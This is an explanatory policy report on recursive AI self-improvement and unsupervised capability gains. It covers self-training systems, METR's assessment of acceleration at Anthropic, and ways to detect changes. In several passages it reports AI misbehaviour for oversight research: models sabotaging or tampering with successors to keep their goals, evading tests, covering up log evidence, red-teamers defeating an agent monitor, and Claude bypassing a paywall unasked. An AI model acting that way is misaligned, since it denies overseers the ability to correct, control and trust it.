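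Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from the same data, depending on how they measured computing resources. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for scarce chips. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. Better software does not increase that number, because it increases the effective computing power for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

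If the second answer is right, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Human researchers could then cause one without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But both answers are uncertain, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no figures for most companies' research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second answer because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

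In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, extra researchers always help but count for less. Ho and Whitfill consider a version in which computing power has about two-thirds of the weight in producing research. Extra researchers then have only a third of the effect they have in the simple model, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Their central estimates of r are 1.2 to 1.9, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.6 against the simple model's threshold of 1. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues depends on estimates from the same source, and it holds only if no such bottleneck appears.

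Much of the dispute is about whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-scale experiment. A fixed saving like this would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments might. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though it is unclear how far such extrapolation can be taken. Ho and Whitfill propose settling such questions with experiments, for example by randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing what they achieve.

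### Two sceptical arguments

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, a hospital cannot adopt a new treatment on the day a model designs it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do from research that companies hand over to it, since slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the work. They also consider that AI might improve rapidly at research on algorithms without getting much better at the wider range of tasks that the economy needs.

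These obstacles are weaker inside an AI company, where the work is mostly digital and a new model can go straight into use. Slow adaptation can also increase the danger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their argument gives good reason to expect the economic effects to lag behind the technology, but it does not show that a laboratory would keep control of what it built.

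Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions the usual argument that an AI system would try to improve itself because becoming more capable would help it achieve almost any goal. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he replies that the system would face the same problem as its human makers, because nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable system has the intended goal.

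An AI system can learn the wrong goal in training even when the goal is stated correctly. Salib describes a program that earned points in a video game for opening chests with keys. Keys never outnumbered chests during training, so the program learned to collect every key, and it continued to do so in games where the extra keys were useless. An AI system that understood this problem might decide not to build an improved version of itself, because that version could pursue a different goal.

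Salib says this applies only if a system can understand the risk before it can improve itself. Salib also concedes that laboratories are deliberately building AI that can improve AI. A company can order its current model to work on a successor whether or not the model has its own reason to want one. Many improvements, such as faster training code or a better tool in the model's scaffold, also pose little threat to a model's goals.

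Even if Salib is right about the motive, the result might not be safe. A company could not reliably direct a model that refused to work on its successor or secretly did the work badly. A model could also do the work but tamper with the successor to preserve its own goals. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way, and Ord notes that a single such system might corrupt every system that follows.

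### Why describing the mechanism does not identify the danger

A process can count as recursive self-improvement whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, so Ord uses the term both for explosions and for gains that quickly fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it as a technical term and use "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. "Intelligence explosion" is no more precise. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of progress take months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the vocabulary since 1965 and finds that most terms never caught on beyond the publication that coined them.

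*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why a legal definition could not rely on the speed of progress to identify self-amplifying improvement. In Burtsev's model, a process amplifies itself when each gain boosts later research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. A company below this threshold can still progress rapidly by buying more chips. A company that has just crossed it may not visibly accelerate at first, and may fall back below it as research gets harder. Counting the decisions people make would not locate the threshold either, because people can remain heavily involved on either side of it.

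Two laboratories may cross the threshold for acceleration together even if neither would alone. Suppose that each gain at one laboratory leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large in its own research and another 0.5 times as large at a rival that copies its methods, and that the same is true of the rival's gains. Each laboratory's progress would fade if it worked alone, but together each gain leads to further gains totalling 1.2 times its size, so progress speeds up. A regulator that examined each laboratory separately would miss the acceleration.

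Even if researchers could measure r reliably, lawmakers would learn from it only whether progress will accelerate. They would also need to know whether people could still stop the systems that progress produces.

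## Can an AI system gain abilities without human supervision?

People responsible for stopping an AI system need to know what it can do, but its abilities can change without anyone deciding they should. Models can already learn from problems they set themselves, training data they wrote, and notes they keep while working. Ordinary training also produces abilities that nobody planned. "Unsupervised" has two meanings, and whether any of this qualifies depends on which one is used.

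### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, "unsupervised" means only that the training data has no labels, whereas in ordinary English it means that nobody is watching and able to step in. An agent that trained itself overnight on a thousand labelled examples, with nobody watching, would be supervised in the machine-learning sense but unsupervised in the ordinary sense.

A statute covering any system that "gains capabilities through unsupervised learning" would cover nearly every language model, because pre-training uses text without human-written labels. It would also miss some systems that direct more of their own learning. SEAL, for example, changes its weights through what engineers call "supervised fine-tuning", even though the model writes the examples. Absolute Zero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Engineers usually treat this as a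 third category, separate from supervised and unsupervised learning.

A similar confusion appears in PauseAI UK's (2026) written evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group proposes amendments that apply to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning" but do not define the phrase. A footnote explains that the group means systems whose behaviour emerges from training and which can operate or adapt without ongoing human guidance. The first condition describes all machine learning, and only the second concerns oversight. Without the footnote, a court could read "adaptive" to include a spam filter that retrains every night under an engineer's supervision, although the group says it wants to exclude AI that poses no additional threat.

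Two proposals for shutdown powers avoid the problem by not mentioning learning. *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) refers to a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, and *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) covers harm through "autonomous or non-autonomous means".

### Models that make their own lessons

A model that learns by solving problems needs problems at the right level of difficulty, which people normally choose. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model create its own. It acts as both a proposer, which makes up programming problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them.

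Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Ordinary Python software runs the program to get the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give a different output on a second run.
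3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks its answers.
4. The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better in both roles.

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer a reward of 0.875, while an impossible one earns nothing. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve. The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

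The average score of a model with about 7 billion weights that already specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of the same size and type, which had learned from problems that people selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice problem was about code. If the researchers had tested only coding, they would have recorded a rise of 5 points and missed the larger gain in mathematics.

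The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a lot of human writing and code, and people designed the three types of problem, the rewards and the checker. Training the model to propose better problems raised the score only slightly. In a test with a general-purpose model of the same size, the full system scored 46.8, and a version that trained only the solver scored 45.4.

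Zhao and colleagues use both meanings of supervision. They write that their approach "requires no human supervision", which is a claim about data, but they conclude that it "still necessitates oversight". One reason is that the reasoning produced by a version built on a Llama model included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A passage like this is weak evidence about what a model would do, but it shows a gap in the set-up, because the Python checker tested only the answers and would have rewarded a correct one whatever reasoning came before it.

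In SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model writes study notes instead of problems. The researchers gave a model a short passage and asked it to list things that follow from the text. They trained the model on its list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. An outer loop then trained the model to write more notes like the ones that had raised its score the most.

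| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice at writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% |

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% came from the model getting better at writing notes, so it became better at improving itself, at least in this narrow task. The first two rounds of practice produced most of the benefit, and each further round added less.

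*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any code, including code that rewrites its scaffold. In both studies, the model could write only training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applied. People also supplied every passage and question in SEAL. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, which would let it learn from any text without human help. People would then need a separate test to tell whether a rising score meant that the model had learned anything useful.

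As the SEAL model learned from one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so later learning could erase it. The SEAL experiment measured whether the model forgot facts, not whether it stopped refusing harmful requests. Still, if a system keeps changing its weights after release, the version in use is no longer the one that was tested for safety before release.

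### Learning on the job

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. It saves notes, past cases and procedures that worked, and its scaffold puts the relevant ones into later prompts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test of this kind of learning, describes all such methods with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the agent has saved outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates the agent. Absolute Zero and SEAL change θ. An agent with frozen weights changes only s, so an inspector who compared its weights before and after an update would find them identical even if the agent had gained a new ability.

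The exam consists of 120 simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each job has five assignments, and later ones build on what the agent could have learned from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or a program's quirks. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. It had a second attempt at each assignment, with feedback on what had gone wrong.

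These results are a poor measure of learning alone. An agent that fails the second assignment never reaches the other three, and one that passes may have had the necessary skill from the start. Across the 17 systems, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from the extra attempt alone.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives stronger evidence that agents can learn from their own work without being taught, because it compares research agents that keep their experience from one task to the next with the same agents starting afresh each time. On average, all five agents found good solutions faster when they kept their experience, and four also had a better starting point. But the benefit varied greatly between agents and between types of task, and each agent's results come from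 only 32 tasks, so the paper does not show that agents learn this way reliably.

Saved notes are usually readable, so a person who opened an agent's files could find a new procedure written out in words, which is impossible with a change spread across billions of weights. But each customer's copy of an agent may build up different notes, and the company that made the model might never see them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes to bring such experience back into training by turning the text of a model's past interactions into lessons. The method needs neither access to the environments where the model worked nor a reward from the developer for each success. It would pass one customer's lessons on to all the others, and would also remove a point at which the developer might have noticed what the model was learning.

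Developers can restore a pause between a system learning something and using it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends collecting experience while the robot works but updating the model offline. The developer then tests the new version on new tasks, old tasks and safety limits, and installs it only if it passes. Rules for products that keep learning after approval could require a similar check. An agent that rewrites its own notes during a job has no equivalent pause.

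### Abilities that nobody planned

Companies train language models to predict text, without specifying each ability the models should gain. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tests, models below a certain scale did no better than chance, and scores rose sharply above that scale.

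Critics replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing measures produce sudden jumps even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a problem takes ten steps and the answer is right only when every step is, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of the problems (0.7 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. A chart of final answers would therefore show a sudden jump even if accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

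*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern across 19 real models tested on reasoning problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero until models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in training, then rose sharply. But a simple trend line through the weaker models' results correctly predicted the stronger models' performance at every step except the last. In one set of problems the last step was an easy division, so the paper attributes the jump to errors that accumulate over the steps.

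Other results are harder to explain this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the analysis with two gradual measures: the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. The jump remained, appearing once a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

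A third explanation is partly chance. Each training run starts from random numbers set by a "seed". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds, and found that some improved steadily while others improved suddenly. It concludes that the probability of learning a skill can rise smoothly with size, even though any single model either learns it or doesn't. Because training many large models would cost too much, the evidence comes from toy models and from large ones whose weights the researchers had partly reset.

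The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that gradual measures remove some jumps in ability but not others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also rejects both extreme positions, and concludes that the answer depends on the task and on what a score means for mastering it. That seems right, and it makes the dispute less important for regulation than it first appears. An AI system that completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing measure is often what matters to the victim. A gradual measure could have given warning, but only if somebody had thought of that ability in advance and measured its steps. If chance plays a large part, a company that trains one very large model can know the odds of a new ability but not whether this model will have it, so an unplanned ability does not prove that the company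 was careless.

### When is an ability new?

Any rule about capability gains also has to establish when the gain happened. The model may have newly learned an ability, or it may already have had the ability and needed a better prompt or tool to show it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of the second case, because its gains came from a better scaffold while the model's weights stayed the same.

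SEAL also includes a less clear-cut case, in which Zweiger and colleagues tested a small model on visual puzzles. The model had to find the pattern in a few worked examples and apply it to a new grid. It solved none of the puzzles when given only the examples. The researchers then let it choose how to train itself on each puzzle, for instance by rotating the examples to make more of them or by changing the learning rate. After it had practised making these choices, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct answer.

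The rise from 0% to 72.5% does not quite show a new ability, because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the same model could solve after training with the best settings people had found. With those settings it scored 100%, so the model got most of the way to a result that people already knew it could reach. But it had to change its weights to get there, so it is not quite right to say that it already had the ability.

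The ambiguity matters because a company could truthfully tell an official that its model had not changed since the last safety test, even if a customer had just given it a tool that made it far more capable. It makes more sense to ask about the whole system, meaning the model plus its scaffold, tools and saved notes. An ability is new in a practical sense if the system in use can do something that the last tested version could not. This definition doesn't settle whether the weights already contained the ability, but an official rarely needs to know that.

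### Who chooses the goal, the data and the test?

Self-directed learning comes in degrees, because a system can choose the goal (the ability to be learned), the data or the test of success without choosing the other two. The table applies these three criteria to the cases above and to the imaginary agent that taught itself contract law.

| Case | What changes | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the test | Who could notice a gain |
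|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Weights | People | The model, within three types of problem | People | The researchers, for abilities they test |
| SEAL, learning from passages | Weights | People | People choose the passages and the model writes the notes | People | The researchers, after each update |
| SEAL, puzzles | Weights | People | People supply the examples and the model decides how to vary them | People | The researchers, after each update |
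| *Continual Learning Exam* agents | Saved notes and skills | People | People set the work and the agent chooses what to keep | People | The examiners, or anyone who reads the notes |
| *Continual AutoResearch* agents | Experience kept between tasks | People | People set the tasks and the agent's own work supplies the experience | People | Anyone who compares them with agents that start afresh |
| Unplanned ability from ordinary training | Weights | People, but not for this ability | People | People, but not for this ability | Whoever thinks of testing for it |
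| Imaginary contract-law agent | Weights | The agent | The agent | The agent | Possibly nobody |

The entry for Absolute Zero's goal is debatable. The table treats the model's problems as data because the model could not have decided to learn chemistry instead of code. But Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their model decides what tasks to learn from, and that could count as choosing what to learn.

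People still control the test in all the working systems here except Online Experiential Learning, which uses no rewards from the developer. *Continual Learning Exam* describes five levels over which the system gradually takes over these choices. At the first level, fixed rules decide what an agent learns from and what it keeps. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself while people set the goals. At the third, it can also do this in unfamiliar fields. At the fourth, the agent also designs research and decides how to check the findings, and at the fifth it chooses its own research goals. Current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex are at the first level, with signs of the second.

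A law that counted learning as self-directed whenever the system made any one of the three choices would cover an office assistant that decides which of its user's preferences to write down, while a law that required all three would cover none of the working systems in the table. The most useful criterion is probably who controls the test of success. While people control it, they have some measure of what the system is learning and can stop rewarding that learning. But they learn only about the abilities the test covers, as the mathematics scores in Absolute Zero illustrate.

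Self-directed learning is also a poor indicator that a model has gained an ability without supervision. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote its own problems while researchers measured its progress. In ordinary training, people choose the goal, the data and the test, but the model can still gain an ability that nobody expected. A law about gains that escaped human notice would have to depend on what the responsible people knew and when.

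## How could self-improvement or an unsupervised gain be detected?

Recursive self-improvement changes the pace of progress, which takes months to show in any data, whereas an unsupervised capability gain could arise overnight in a single copy of one system. An official could look for evidence of either in the inputs to AI research (such as computing power and labour); in its outputs (what models can do); in records of changes to weights, data and scaffolds; and in how systems behave in use.

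### Inputs: chips, labour and review

Computing power is the easiest input for an outsider to check, because a data centre needs chips, buildings and electricity that somebody has to supply. But it is a poor guide to whether AI is improving AI. A company can make faster progress by buying more chips, without any feedback loop, and a loop that works through better software need not involve unusual purchases. An official who watched only the size of training runs would have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

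The share of research that AI does is closer to what the definitions describe. Code is the easiest part to count. Code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

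Writing code is only part of research. Ginns and colleagues cite two broader company figures, that AI leads 26% of research at Anthropic and that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold at OpenAI, but both are hard to interpret. Anthropic's percentage depends on how the company divides up its work. If ten people each lead a project and agents then start 90 small ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI leads 90% of the projects although people lead as many as before. OpenAI's figure measures how much work agents do, not how much of it is useful, and an elevenfold rise could mean going from one workday to 11 or from 10 to 110.

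AI can do a large share of the work without doing much of the important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting this could soon change.

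The share of work that no person reviews is the most relevant input for detecting unsupervised gains. A log can record that an engineer approved every change, and a company can truthfully report this, even as engineers read less and less of the code. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has far less time to read each line. An inspector could test how closely engineers review changes by planting known errors in a sample and counting how many they catch.

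### Outputs: benchmarks and time horizons

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. A single benchmark stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, but Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. An analyst can then fit one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and compare the slopes.

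The result of a test for acceleration depends partly on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One used only models that beat every earlier release, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single strong model can also look like an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Claude Mythos Preview scored so well simply because it was larger than earlier Claude models, in which case progress might slow again with later models. The required success rate matters too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks that models complete half the time, but roughly on the trend for tasks they complete 80% of the time.

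That trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people took. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was as long as 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That growth is fast but steady. Self-sustaining acceleration would shorten the doubling time, though a surge in spending on chips could do the same.

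These measurements are getting harder to make. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, within a year. Timing several people on many tasks of that length could take longer than a company needs to produce its next model. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and by November it needed much longer tasks. Anthropic has the same problem. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company lowered its confidence in its August assessment of AI's effect on its research because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate".

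Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and the results were less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to research requires similar judgement, so a long time horizon does not show that AI could run the whole research process.

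### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

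METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
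| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because points on the index have no natural size, so steady progress looks like acceleration if the scale is stretched at the top. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it was.

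Unreleased models strengthened the case that progress had accelerated lastingly. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR said only that they made a lasting change more plausible. An outsider who dated progress by product launches would have had weaker evidence.

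METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause. METR's best guess for October 2026 is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the main estimate implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's assessment.

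Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment. METR says researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead asks how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. If better software and more training compute each used to provide half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software research also needs experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra suggests that the figure may now be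 about ten.

Anthropic's staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a fourfold speedup with giving every employee four hours for each hour of the day, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thought even that speedup very unlikely when it examined an earlier claim by Anthropic.

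A controlled experiment would be better than a poll, but these have also become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. It started a larger study that August but concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were unreliable. Any such study needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and those who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

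*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but companies also need chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. Ten times as much labour would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. When Tadepalli counts the extra chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

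Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument does not refute METR's estimate. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI contributed indirectly to the gains from those chips. But the distinction matters in practice, because limiting computing for experiments would slow the process more if Tadepalli is right. The evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster is fairly good, and AI is plausibly a major cause. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw non-public evidence.

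In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a law drew the line at exactly 2, measurement error could decide a case, because the error is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

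METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could refuse individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. Any monitoring law, including the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have to deal with companies' control of this evidence.

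### Records of change

A record can show immediately that a system has changed, whereas a benchmark has to be run first. The simplest method is to give each file a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one weight does. A company could store the fingerprints of each system's weights, training data and scaffold, with the name of the person who approved that version. An inspector could then check whether the system in use is the one the company tested.

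This would catch the imaginary agent that trained itself in contract law overnight, because its new weights would not match any approved version. It would also catch an agent that rewrote its own scaffold. Agents that save notes are harder to monitor this way because their files change all day, and an alarm for every change would be useless. Weights also change constantly during a training run, so it is more useful then to record who started the run, what data it used and how it measured success.

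Fingerprints do not show what a change does, because a minor correction and a dangerous new ability both produce a new code. Records would also miss an ability that arose unexpectedly in an authorised training run, because the run would be properly documented. To find it, somebody would have to compare the new version with the old one in tests, using the tools and notes that the system has in practice.

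Records can help establish who knew of a change and when, which determines whether a gain was unsupervised. At Anthropic, METR could also use dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, based on the day most employees got access to each unreleased model.

Records need protection from the systems they describe, since an agent that can change its own weights may also be able to change the log. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. A company could keep its logs on a separate computer that agents cannot alter. It could also be required to send each fingerprint of the weights to an inspector immediately, to guard against the company editing its own records. This would not reveal trade secrets, because nobody can reconstruct the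 weights from a fingerprint.

### Conduct in use

Companies can also monitor what a system does while in use, such as which files it opens, which websites it contacts and what permissions it requests. This can reveal abilities that nobody tested for. If an agent breaks into a network that its developer thought it couldn't breach, the break-in proves that it has that ability, regardless of its benchmark scores.

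An AI system's behavior is weaker evidence of where an ability came from. Bot Mutiny describes an incident in which Claude was working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Without being asked, it requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. Going beyond its instructions does not mean that Claude had learned anything new, and the incident has no bearing on recursive self-improvement.

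An agent that behaves normally may still have changed. It may have a new ability that none of its tasks has required so far. Models may also detect when they are being tested and behave differently than in real use.

The software that monitors agents can also fail. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. METR had found weaknesses at Anthropic in a similar exercise in March. In both exercises, people were looking for the weaknesses, so the results do not show that an AI system had exploited them.

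### Why most alarms would be false

A company or regulator could combine these signals into an automatic alarm. But if the events it is meant to detect are rare, most of its alarms would be false even if it is accurate, as in medical screening for a rare disease.

Suppose that the alarm reviews 10,000 runs and that one of them is a true event, such as an unapproved change that gives a system a dangerous ability. The alarm catches 95% of true events and goes off by mistake in 0.5% of the other runs. On average, this gives:

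- True alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 50) ≈ 2%

Now suppose every alarm triggers a second, independent test that catches 90% of true events and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. This leaves 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 true alarms and 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false ones, so about 63% of the alarms that pass both tests are real. The 2% chance after the first test alone may justify a closer look at a run, but it would be a weak basis for shutting down a data centre.

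Requiring a second test lowers the share of true events caught to 85.5%, and a real event can continue while that test is under way.

These figures are hypothetical, and the least certain is how often true events happen. The next table shows the same two tests with only that rate changed.

| True events | Real alarms after one test | Real alarms after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 0.2% | 15% |
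| 1 in 10,000 runs | 2% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 16% | 94% |

An official would therefore need to know roughly how common such events are before deciding how much to trust an alarm. A large laboratory would also get many false alarms, because it runs so many training jobs. The faulty upgrade at Anthropic affected tens of thousands of jobs, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms for every 10,000.

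The improvement to 63% also depends on the two tests being independent. If both rely on the same activity log, a routine software update that makes an agent's activity look suspicious could trigger a false alarm in both. If the second test wrongly confirmed half of the first test's false alarms, only about 3% of the remaining alarms would be real. A better second test would use different evidence. For example, if a system's fingerprint does not match any approved version, testers could run the changed system and the approved one on the same tasks to see whether the changed system has gained an ability.

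## Where have AI developers set their own thresholds?

A test result leads to action only if someone has set a threshold for it in advance. Three of the largest developers have published thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are company policies that name dangerous abilities and say what the company will do when a model has them. Some laws now require companies to publish these frameworks, but the companies still choose what goes in them.

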